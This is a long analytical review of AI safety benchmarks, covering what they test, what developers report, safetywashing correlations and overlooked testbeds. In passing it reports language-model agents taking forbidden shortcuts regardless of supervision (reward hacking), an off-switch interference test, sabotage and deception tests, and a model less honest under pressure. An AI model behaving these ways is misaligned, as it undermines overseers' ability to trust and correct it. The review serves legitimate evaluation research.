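Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review by how well people understood the risk. Of these, 170 (81%) test for a known harm with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of a known harm. GPTFuzz, for example, automatically and repeatedly alters jailbreak prompts to find versions that work. Five cover problems that other machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore, such as models failing in conditions unlike their training data. Only two look for harms that nobody had foreseen. One of them, LLMArena, puts several models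 together and can reveal problems that appear only when models interact, such as herding.

The benchmark format accounts for part of this imbalance, because it is hard to write fixed tasks and a scoring rule for a harm that nobody has imagined. Open-ended tools such as Petri are better suited to looking for such harms, but may not appear in a count of benchmarks. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, a fault their makers could fix more easily.

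In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A pass rate also ignores how often a risk comes up. Yu and colleagues estimated the effect of frequency for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 95% of hateful ones. They multiplied the share it failed to refuse by how often such requests appear in a collection of real chats. By this estimate, about one request in 91,000 would get an unsafe answer about self-harm, compared with one in 15,000 for hateful content. The rate for hateful content is six times as high, although a bad answer about self-harm may well do more damage.

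*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that the 40 benchmarks in its catalogue focus more on outside pressure, such as malicious users and prompt injection, than on agents' own failings. They hardly test robustness, which broadly means whether safe behaviour holds up when conditions change.

One neglected failing can occur without an attacker. When an agent's working memory fills up, its software may summarise the conversation so far and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", so the agent carries on without asking. A benchmark of short tasks would miss this because it would never fill the memory. Some private tests do look for agents' own failings, including the six on deception and sabotage that Apollo Research ran on GPT-6 Astra, so the gap in testing overall is smaller than the gap in public benchmarks.

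These gaps matter because a model's good result on prompt injection is little evidence that it is safe from untested risks. The same review ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10, no more than random rankings would produce.

Datasets of text prompts also cover deliberate attacks more than ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues found 13 datasets since August 2023 that use elaborate jailbreaks, but very few that contain natural conversations. Researchers wrote most of the hand-written datasets themselves, and language models generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024. Such prompts may not resemble what a distressed or confused person would type.

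Most of the prompts are also in English. Of the 144 datasets in the review, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, 10 are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The other 16 combine English with at least one other language. One of these covers 106 languages, but its makers machine-translated the test cases from English, so it can't test for dangers specific to another culture. The remaining 143 datasets cover 31 languages in total. The true share of English may be somewhat lower, because Röttger and colleagues asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit and could easily have missed datasets that circulate mainly in other languages.

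### Benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists abilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 194,955 benchmark questions tested 13 of these abilities and nine tendencies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies it tested. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

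No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. Only 17 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 with hacking. Prandi and colleagues conclude that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous abilities.

That conclusion goes too far, because the questions came from only six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues took five from the public reports of five large developers and added Humanity's Last Exam. Two of the six, BBQ and MMLU, supplied 89% of the questions. MMLU tests general knowledge with school and professional exam questions, so there is no reason to expect it to test whether a model can copy itself.

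Tests of some of the missing abilities already existed. OpenAI had released MLE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, in 2024. The study's table of tests that companies report includes biology tests from SecureBio, used by both OpenAI and Anthropic, but these are not among the six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks whose questions seemed relevant to the code, and they may not have had access to SecureBio's. So the near absence of questions about biological weapons doesn't mean that companies weren't testing for that risk.

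The apparent strengths are equally doubtful. By the study's count, 88% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, but only 642 test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the rest are included because they test for hallucination, which the study treats as a component of manipulation. More than 80% of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination.

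*Bench-2-CoP* shows that a developer couldn't satisfy the code by reporting its usual scores on well-known public benchmarks. This finding is about which tests get chosen, and is little evidence of what other tests were available.

### What developers leave out of their reports

The largest study of which AI risks get measured, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers social impacts. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Each report was scored from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A vague sentence was enough for a 1, so the table counts only reports with nothing on a topic.

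| Topic | Developer reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 171 (92%) | 0 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 162 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 465 |
| Unequal performance across groups of people | 121 (65%) | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 109 (59%) | 154 |
| Financial costs | 100 (54%) | 164 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |

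Bias is the clearest case of a risk that is neglected even though many tests for it exist. The SafetyPrompts review lists 33 datasets devoted to it, and outsiders ran hundreds of bias evaluations on the same developers' models. By contrast, a better list of benchmarks would not help with labour, because no set of prompts can reveal what a company pays its content moderators. Outsiders depend on the company to disclose it.

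Outside evaluations scored 2.64 for detail on average, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The gap is partly due to how the studies were selected. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so nearly all of them had something substantial to score. The researchers included developers' reports whether or not these mentioned the topic.

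Developers' reporting on the environment has also declined. The average score fell from 2.25 for models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Many new developers entered the sample in between, which could by itself lower the average, but individual companies also began reporting in less detail. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 two years later, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, when the sample had only 11 models.

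To learn why, the team interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid because they don't want to look bad.

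The same motives help explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. A chatbot that insults a customer embarrasses the company immediately. One interviewee said that corporate risk management already covered toxicity, while bias was less closely tied to reputation. Toxic language is also easier to define and measure.

Other interviewees blamed a lack of staff and of good methods. One said of biases that "there are no evals for them", although Röttger and colleagues had found 33 datasets. If the interviewee didn't know about these datasets, a curated list could have helped. But the interviewee had just said that bias depends heavily on context, so may have meant that the available tests don't fit any particular use.

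Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, and the interviewees knew more about their own employers than about the industry. Still, they had little motive to invent claims that their own companies hide weak points. Most of the reasons they gave concern incentives, which a list or a recommendation wouldn't change.

The study left out dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, so it can't show whether companies moved staff from bias to those risks. Such a shift seems possible, given how many tests of hacking and biology now appear in system cards.

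### Newer tests and older favourites

Developers also seem to prefer older tests. The five datasets they reported most often all dated from 2020 or 2022, while 71% of those in the SafetyPrompts review were from 2023 or later. This comparison exaggerates the preference, because the review counted datasets until December 2024 but model releases only until July, so developers could not have used the newest datasets. Some of the models were released much earlier, including GPT-4 in March 2023.

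Of the 85 datasets available at the end of 2023, 43 (51%) were from that year. If the 2024 datasets appeared at a steady pace, the share from 2023 or later would have reached about 65% by late July 2024. If the five favourites had been drawn at random from those 85 datasets, the chance that all five would predate 2023 would be under 3%.

The format of the favourites also suggests habit. Only nine of the 144 datasets ask a model to complete text, a task that suited the models of 2020, yet two of the five favourites, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, are among them. Developers had 88 chat-style datasets to choose from by the end of 2024, though fewer when they made these choices.

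Some delay is unavoidable because a test needs time to become known. But most tests in this field are less than two years old, so even a short delay means that developers overlook many of them.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Another problem with TruthfulQA, the dataset that developers reported most often, is that models may do better on it simply because they are more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety tests have this problem. The title refers to presenting progress in general ability as progress in safety.

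The analysis began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability in subjects such as school mathematics and medicine. It put the test scores on a common scale and combined them into one capability score per model. This score is a weighted average, with weights from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation across the ability tests.

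The team then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues considered correlations below 0.40 low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
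| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, scenes that contain the answer | Answering correctly | 0.77 |
| BBQ, scenes that don't | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting the attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
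| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests had a high correlation. With only 26 models, a true correlation of zero could easily come out as 0.3 or -0.3, so the results for jailbreaks are consistent with no relation. The figures near 0.8 are much too high to be due to chance.

The two halves of BBQ show how much the choice of score matters. In one half, each scene contains the answer, so the model only has to read carefully, which more capable models do better. BBQ uses this half as a check on the other, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

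The scoring rule can have the same effect even when the questions don't change. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%, while model B is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 100%. A's confidence matches its accuracy, and B is overconfident. The Brier score, a common way to score stated confidence, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A gets 0.24 and B gets 0.10. Lower is better, so B gets the better score because it is right more often, despite its overconfidence. In the study, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

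Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the study, also helped write some of the tests, but the results don't look like an attempt to favour his own work. One of his tests, WMDP, came out as hard to use for safetywashing, though it gives higher scores to models that know less, which almost guarantees a negative correlation. ETHICS, on which he was the lead author, had one of the highest correlations in the table.

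Ren and colleagues also argue that people often count research as safety work because a famous safety researcher or a company's safety team produced it, even when a similar paper by someone else would pass as ordinary capabilities research. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) warn that without clear standards, priorities will depend on what a popular person supports or what excites a grant-maker. Both claims are plausible, but the study's data concern test scores and don't bear on either.

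### What critics replied

One reader of the post, shash42, objected that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the tests themselves. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive even though its questions hadn't changed. Someone could also deliberately lower a test's correlation by choosing models with extra safety training.

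The author posting as adamk largely agreed. He replied that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't establish a cause, and that the method works best among models trained in similar ways. He defended the method as a practical first step for finding safety problems that will persist as models grow.

Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that correlation doesn't measure the size of the improvement. If the best and worst models differ by only one point on a test, nobody can advertise that difference as a breakthrough, even if the scores closely follow capability. Adamk accepted this too.

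A test with a high correlation can still be useful to some people. A hospital that wants a truthful model has no reason to care whether the truthfulness comes from safety research or a larger computing budget. The correlation matters more to a funder deciding which problems need extra work and to a reader of a system card who takes a higher score as evidence of special effort.

### Results on newer models

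Nobody seems to have repeated the original analysis on newer models. The closest study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It measured capability with only two tests, MMLU and GPQA, and most of its safety tests differed from those in the original analysis.

Their results also depended on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and identifies the unsafe ones. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that the model judged safe correlated at only 0.16.

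F1 has a worse flaw, because a program can score well on it by always giving the same answer. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than that of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

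A weak model can also appear safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models in the study, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it couldn't finish the tasks. On R-Judge, the same model wrongly labeled 96% of the harmless records unsafe.

The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability was 0.08 among the first 21 models and 0.34 after Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 41. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations on older models. The attacks differed, so this doesn't prove a change, but it is what shash42's objection would predict if developers have been training their best models hardest against jailbreaks.

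Scores on τ²-bench, which measures how well agents complete ordinary customer-service tasks, had a correlation of 0.60 with capability. Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios had a correlation of −0.44 with capability, which shrank to −0.16 in the larger group. More capable models were therefore not consistently safer or more dangerous. Results from small groups can also be misleading. Two of the safety scores seemed to trade off against each other among the first seven models (−0.64), but the correlation disappeared among 18 (0.02).

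Scores on tests of similar harms did correlate. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, both of which measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but it suggests that developers could drop some overlapping tests of harmful requests and spend the time on risks they don't yet measure.

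An average score can hide those risks. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of Stanford's AIR-Bench, tested 14 models on requests that regulations or company policies restrict. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because their companies' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. These scores are reassuring for customers who use the filtered service, but they don't measure how the models themselves would respond.

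Nearly all the models scored above 0.75 on requests for non-consensual nude images, while many scored below 0.10 on automated decision-making and on advice in heavily regulated industries. Developers may have put less work into the low-scoring areas. They may also disagree with the benchmark's definition of harm, since many users want chatbots to answer their legal and medical questions.

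## Why useful testbeds are overlooked

Most safety tests never appear in a system card, and some don't deserve to. A neglected testbed counts as overlooked only if it measures something that matters, if it does so validly, and if no test already in use measures the same thing.

A lack of citations doesn't establish any of these. A test may have few citations because it is bad or because it is only six months old, and citations don't capture private use by companies.

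The third condition is the hardest to check because companies keep so many of their tests private. One test also can't automatically substitute for another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, the four agent benchmarks whose rankings disagreed covered three different kinds of risk.

### Language models on a 2017 grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small grid environments in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In several, the agent sees a reward while a hidden score records whether it did what the designer wanted. The researchers who built the grids, at the AI company DeepMind, considered them minimal checks, because an agent that misbehaves in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one.

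DeepMind built the grids for agents that learn by trial and error and don't use language. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted them to text and ran four language models on them. In one grid, the agent should avoid a shortcut whether or not a supervisor is present, but all four models preferred the shortcut either way. GPT-5-mini earned an average visible reward of 28.1 but a hidden score of 13.4.

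Other results look more like confusion than cheating. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to travel around a circuit and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single tile, which Çağatan and Zhao call reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the score. But a successful exploit should earn more visible reward than completing laps, and GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.4 points, while a Qwen model that completed laps averaged 24.1.

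The prompts also didn't tell the models what the goal was. When Çağatan and Zhao told a second Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which closed more than half the gap to the first model's 48.4. These figures suggest that unclear instructions were a large part of the problem, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that they weren't the main part.

A model can also get a safe score by accident. In a grid that tests whether agents interfere with being switched off, one model got a nearly perfect hidden score because it wrongly treated the off-switch tile as an object to collect and walked into it.

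The gridworlds therefore have doubtful validity as a test for new commercial models, and more realistic tests compete with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on reward hacking in the model's own training and on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being detected, but it has no section on gridworlds.

The grids are more useful for research because anyone can train a small model in them and watch its behaviour change. Çağatan and Zhao did this with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) used five of the grids to study whether agents could learn safety rules from experience, and recreated the same dangers in realistic tasks such as moving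 a database.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) listed the gridworlds first among its benchmarks. But its readers probably worked mostly on robots and game-playing agents, so the recommendation may never have reached the people who test chatbots.

### MACHIAVELLI has regular users

MACHIAVELLI, released in 2023, looks like another neglected testbed to anyone who reads only system cards. The model plays a text-based story game, pursuing goals by choosing actions from a menu. Each action has labels for the harm it does and the power it brings. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which uses the games to test a way of steering agents, explains that power here is the sum of physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being and social influence.

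According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained without ethical limits were the best at reaching their goals and behaved the worst. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving well.

Anthropic's card has no section on MACHIAVELLI. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 doesn't report it either, although Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company, helped write the test. But CAIS still runs it on leading models for its dashboard. A leaderboard can evidently keep a test in use without help from model developers, so MACHIAVELLI doesn't count as overlooked.

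### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which tests a group of agents. Five copies of a model share a resource, such as a lake full of fish. Each simulated month, they decide how much to catch and then talk. A run lasts twelve months unless the stock collapses first.

Slight overfishing can empty the lake within three months. Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can then catch 10 tonnes each indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. The same catch then leaves 20, which grow to 40, less than the 60 tonnes needed for the third month's catch.

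All but the most powerful models of 2024 failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22%. Groups lasted four months longer when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

Researchers have kept using GovSim. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) revisited the original experiments, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the relationships between agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) adds an agent that may seize everything in the shared pool, whereas GovSim gives all agents equal rights. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents govern the fishery themselves and can fine or expel each other. Self-governance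 raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there weren't enough for everyone.

Anthropic's 2026 card covers teams of agents, but only in its capability tests, which measure how well the agents program together. None of the four prominent safety leaderboards includes a test of cooperation.

GovSim may be overlooked partly because it suits a research paper better than a system card. It scores a group of agents, while a company releases a single model that customers will combine in ways the company can't predict. The results are also noisy. *Relational Priors* used five runs for each condition. If three of five groups survive, the estimated survival rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. A precise estimate requires many more runs, each with up to 60 decisions about the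 catch plus the agents' conversations.

A company would also want evidence that restraint in a fishing game predicts how agents will share a resource such as a computing budget. With that evidence, GovSim would meet all three conditions. It is already the strongest candidate of the group, because it addresses a risk that tests of single models can't reveal and has no obvious rival in use.

### Harms that get lost in translation

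One prompt in Aya Red-teaming asks, in Filipino, why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out, and a tester outside the Philippines might not see what is wrong with the question. Aya Red-teaming is a list of prompts, not strictly a testbed, but it addresses one of the clearest gaps in safety testing, the shortage of non-English tests.

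Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write the 7,419 prompts in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. The writers marked each harm as "global" if people anywhere would recognise it and "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. About a third of the harms were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Training a model only on examples of local harm cut its globally harmful answers by 78%, more than training on global examples did.

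Cohere and its research arm created the set, so Cohere almost certainly knew about it. Yet for the multilingual safety scores in *Command A* (2025), its report on a later model, Cohere translated English prompts by machine and had annotators correct them. The report reasonably explains that using the same prompts in every language allows direct comparison. If Hindi speakers write their own prompts and a model does worse in Hindi, their prompts may just be harder. Aakanksha and colleagues had the same concern, so they made a translated version of their English prompts. But prompts first written in English will contain few harms specific to the Philippines.

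Scoring is another obstacle. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) explains that the multilingual model's developers in Spain built their own safety test because the method used for Cohere's earlier Aya 23 model relied on two closed systems as judges, one of which, GPT-4, required payment. Aya Red-teaming has the same difficulty, since Aakanksha and colleagues also used GPT-4 to decide which answers were harmful.

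Large companies also have private equivalents. Anthropic tests harmful requests on 16 subjects in seven languages, five of which are also in Aya Red-teaming. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.7% of the time without the instructions Anthropic adds on its website, and 99.5% with them. Both figures combine all seven languages. If the languages count equally, a model that scored 80% in one and 97% in the other six would average about 95%, and nobody outside the company would know which language was weak.

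So Aya Red-teaming is only partly overlooked. Companies do test in other languages, but their published results say little about local harms.

### Animals

*Road to AnimalHarmBench* (Kaņepājs and Li, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of more than a year of false starts by volunteers working on tests of harm to animals. One engineer dropped the project when other things in his life got in the way. Another researcher wrote a working test overnight in February 2024, but the group put it on hold because a different team was about to publish something similar. Kaņepājs and Li say that companies don't widely use that team's test.

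Once an advocacy group, now called Sentient Futures, paid Kaņepājs to work on AnimalHarmBench, one full-time person with many collaborators finished it in about three months, spending a few hundred dollars on computing. The benchmark has over 3,000 questions, such as how to torture a small animal, and AI judges decide whether each answer raises or lowers the risk of harm.

The first version had faults. A reader pointed out that the judges' scores correlated with one another at only 0.35 to 0.40, and Kaņepājs agreed that this was mediocre. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* says the first version was slow and repetitive, and let models score well by refusing to answer. It also says the first version wasn't built on a common framework such as Inspect, but Kaņepājs and Li say they did use Inspect, on the advice of staff at Anthropic.

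The second version scores a model's reasoning on 13 criteria, such as whether it offers less harmful alternatives. Its name changed to ANIMA in May 2026, after another group gave an unrelated benchmark the old name. According to Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, the library now includes the benchmark, so setting it up should no longer put many people off.

TAC, a newer test, measures what agents do. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models ticket-booking tools and requests that didn't mention animals. A user might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the seven options include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls and a flamenco show. Choosing at random across the 13 scenarios would avoid harm to animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harm 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models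 did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 at 19%.

The low scores don't necessarily mean that the models are indifferent to animals. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful option the best match for each request, and they accept that a model may choose it for that reason. Independent experts also did not check which options count as harmful. Scores ranged from 83% for swimming with dolphins in Hawaii to 1% for a marine park in Orlando, so a different set of 13 scenarios could have produced a very different average.

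The models avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often when the instructions said that the travel company valued animals. This suggests that they can take animals into account when someone gives them a reason to. Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) say in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a shorter account by members of the same team, that they are working on a comparison with human travel agents. That comparison would help a good deal, since human agents might well book a bullfight too.

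Anthropic's card has 27 pages on the model's own welfare but no section on animals. The EU's code of practice mentions non-human welfare as something for companies to consider, but doesn't include it among the four risks that every signatory agrees to assess. Companies therefore have little legal reason to report on it.

Some staff at AI companies apparently want to do more. CaML, a group that helped make both ANIMA and TAC, reports in Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* that company employees called the lack of benchmarks their greatest obstacle. The post also says that many researchers need outside evidence to argue for change, and that companies worry about turning their models into "ardent vegans". These are second-hand reports from people who build benchmarks and were looking for funding. If a lack of benchmarks had been the main obstacle, companies should have begun reporting results once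 one was available, but the test now called ANIMA was in Inspect Evals by December 2025, more than eight months before Anthropic's card came out.

A company might still respond to a risk without reporting a test of it. CaML found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worst on its test and that Opus 4.6 later did best. It attributes the change to an instruction about animals in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. It is unknown whether any benchmark influenced that instruction.

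### What held each test back

| Test | Access | Likely main obstacle | Best argument for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | On a list by 2022 | Built for an older kind of agent | More realistic tests exist |
| GovSim | Public code | Scores a group and needs many runs | No proven link to real deployments |
| Aya Red-teaming | Public dataset | Hard to compare languages; needs a judge | Companies have private equivalents |
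| AnimalHarmBench 1.0 | Slow to run | Unreliable scoring | Its sponsors replaced it |
| ANIMA and TAC | In Inspect Evals | Outside what companies count as safety | People disagree about the right answers |

Being left off lists doesn't look like the main reason any of these testbeds was overlooked. But these cases can't show how often it is the main reason, because the table is probably missing the most overlooked testbeds. A testbed that no list, library or later paper mentioned would be very hard to find.

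Better lists and libraries might still help in some cases. A newcomer's survey, *Write Down the Problem*, says that many evaluations stay "siloed off in their own implementations". It recommends HELM Safety and Inspect as starting points, but HELM Safety includes none of the tests in the table. The author had spent only about three days on the subject, but newcomers are the readers who depend most on such recommendations.

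A well-known advocate might help GovSim more than the gridworlds, because a recommendation can't change how little a 2017 grid resembles an office computer. The animal tests have many advocates, but most are outside the companies. A developer reporting TAC results would also have to disclose that its agent books bullfights. Embarrassment can't fully explain why these tests are overlooked, because companies publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reports in its card that the new model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors.

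Companies also have good reason to prefer their own tests, which they can aim at the weaknesses of their latest models. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and for GPT-6 Astra it retired two prompt-injection tests that had become too easy. An outsider's test that stays the same for years will have trouble displacing these tests, even if the company's staff know and respect it.

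### A randomised trial

Case histories can't separate the effect of curation from everything else that happened to a testbed. A trial that delayed the listing of randomly chosen testbeds would measure only the effect of being listed, so a fuller trial should also control which testbeds get working software.

Suppose researchers collect 80 little-used testbeds. Before the trial, a panel that doesn't know who made each one rates its importance and validity and checks whether a test in use already covers the same risk. The researchers then sort the testbeds into 20 groups of four, so that those in a group resemble each other in subject, age, cost and past use. Within each group, chance decides which testbed gets which treatment for the first year:

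| | Not in the library | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| **Not on the list** | No change | Working software only |
| **On the list** | Publicity only | Both |

After the year, every testbed gets both treatments, so no author loses out permanently.

If listing alone increased use, many people hadn't known about the tests. If only the library increased use, the main problem was getting the tests to run. If only the two together had a large effect, people need to hear about a test and find it easy to use. If none of these increased use, the more likely causes would be poor quality, private alternatives or a lack of interest in the risk. The panel's ratings would help distinguish these explanations, since curation that works properly should increase the use of good testbeds more than bad ones.

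The main outcome should be the number of runs completed by people other than the authors. Inspect doesn't report this centrally, so all 80 testbeds would need a small counter that users could switch off. The researchers could also search papers for reported results and ask companies' evaluation staff in confidence which testbeds they had tried. Otherwise the trial would miss private use, which may be the most important kind.

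A trial with 80 testbeds could detect only a large effect. Because use varies so much, it makes sense to analyse the logarithm of the number of runs. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.5, which means that a testbed one standard deviation above the middle gets about 4.5 times as many runs as one in the middle. Comparing 40 listed testbeds with 40 unlisted ones then gives a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/40), or 0.34. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.94, which corresponds to 2.6 times as many runs. If the grouping removes half of the variance, that factor falls to about 1.9. The trial would almost certainly miss a modest benefit, such as 20% more runs.

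Teams also have limited time, so one that runs a listed testbed may skip an unlisted one it would otherwise have tried. This would make listing seem more effective than it is. The researchers could check for this by counting total runs before and during the trial. If the total stayed the same while the listed testbeds gained runs, the list would only have moved attention from some neglected tests to others.

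A further trial could test the effect of endorsements by having a well-known researcher list, say, 40 testbeds they would be willing to recommend, then publicly recommend a random 20. The recommendations would still reflect the researcher's judgement, which the Twitter trials left out by choosing papers at random.
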